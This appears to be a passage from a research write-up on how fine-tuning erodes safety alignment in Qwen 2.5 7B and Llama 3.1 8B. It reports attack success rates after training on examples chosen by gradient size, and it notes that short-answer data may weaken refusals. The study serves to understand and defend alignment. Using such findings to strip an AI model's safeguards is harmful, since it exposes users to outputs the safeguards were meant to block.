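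| Model | Examples used | Attack success rate | KL from pre-trained | KL from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 18.4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 12.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Medium gradients | 5.8 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 15.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Medium gradients | 4.9 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this training, the success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. All three selections made the models less safe, but examples with large gradients reduced safety the most and left the models closest to their pre-trained versions.

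Bach and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that large gradients just move a model further in any direction. In a longer experiment with four tasks in a row, limiting the size of each update lowered Qwen's average attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while choosing examples with medium gradients lowered it to 10.2%.

The evidence that these examples push the model back towards pre-training is weaker. Using the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in a given part of the model, the researchers measured how closely each example's gradient matched the direction back towards pre-training. The cosine was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones in one part of Qwen's final layer, and 0.104 and 0.102 in one part of Llama's. The middle layers showed no effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

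The format of the examples may matter more. Those with large gradients were mostly questions with short answers, while the aligned models tended to write long ones. Training on short answers could weaken a model's tendency to explain why it won't help, even if the model has no general tendency to revert to its pre-trained behaviour. Comparing training on short and long answers with equally large gradients would test this.

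### Lateness, strength or what comes next

The evidence suggests that how easily alignment is lost depends mainly on the training that follows, and secondarily on the strength and breadth of the original training. There is no good evidence that lateness matters by itself. In the DPO experiments, changing the order of two objectives had a small effect on the final results for each. Performance on the first objective was maintained when training on the second also supported it and fell when it didn't, although these experiments never followed the same first stage with two different second stages.

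Late alignment may still be fragile in practice. Developers often add it with a small, narrow dataset, and users may later fine-tune the model on data that contains no safety examples. But alignment trained early on the same dataset would have the same weaknesses and would also go through more subsequent training.

To test this directly, researchers could train one model on objective A and then B, train another on B and then A, and finally train both on the same unrelated data. If alignment learned later is easier to lose, the models should forget more of each objective in this final stage when it was learned second than when it was learned first, among preference pairs that had similar margins when the stage began.
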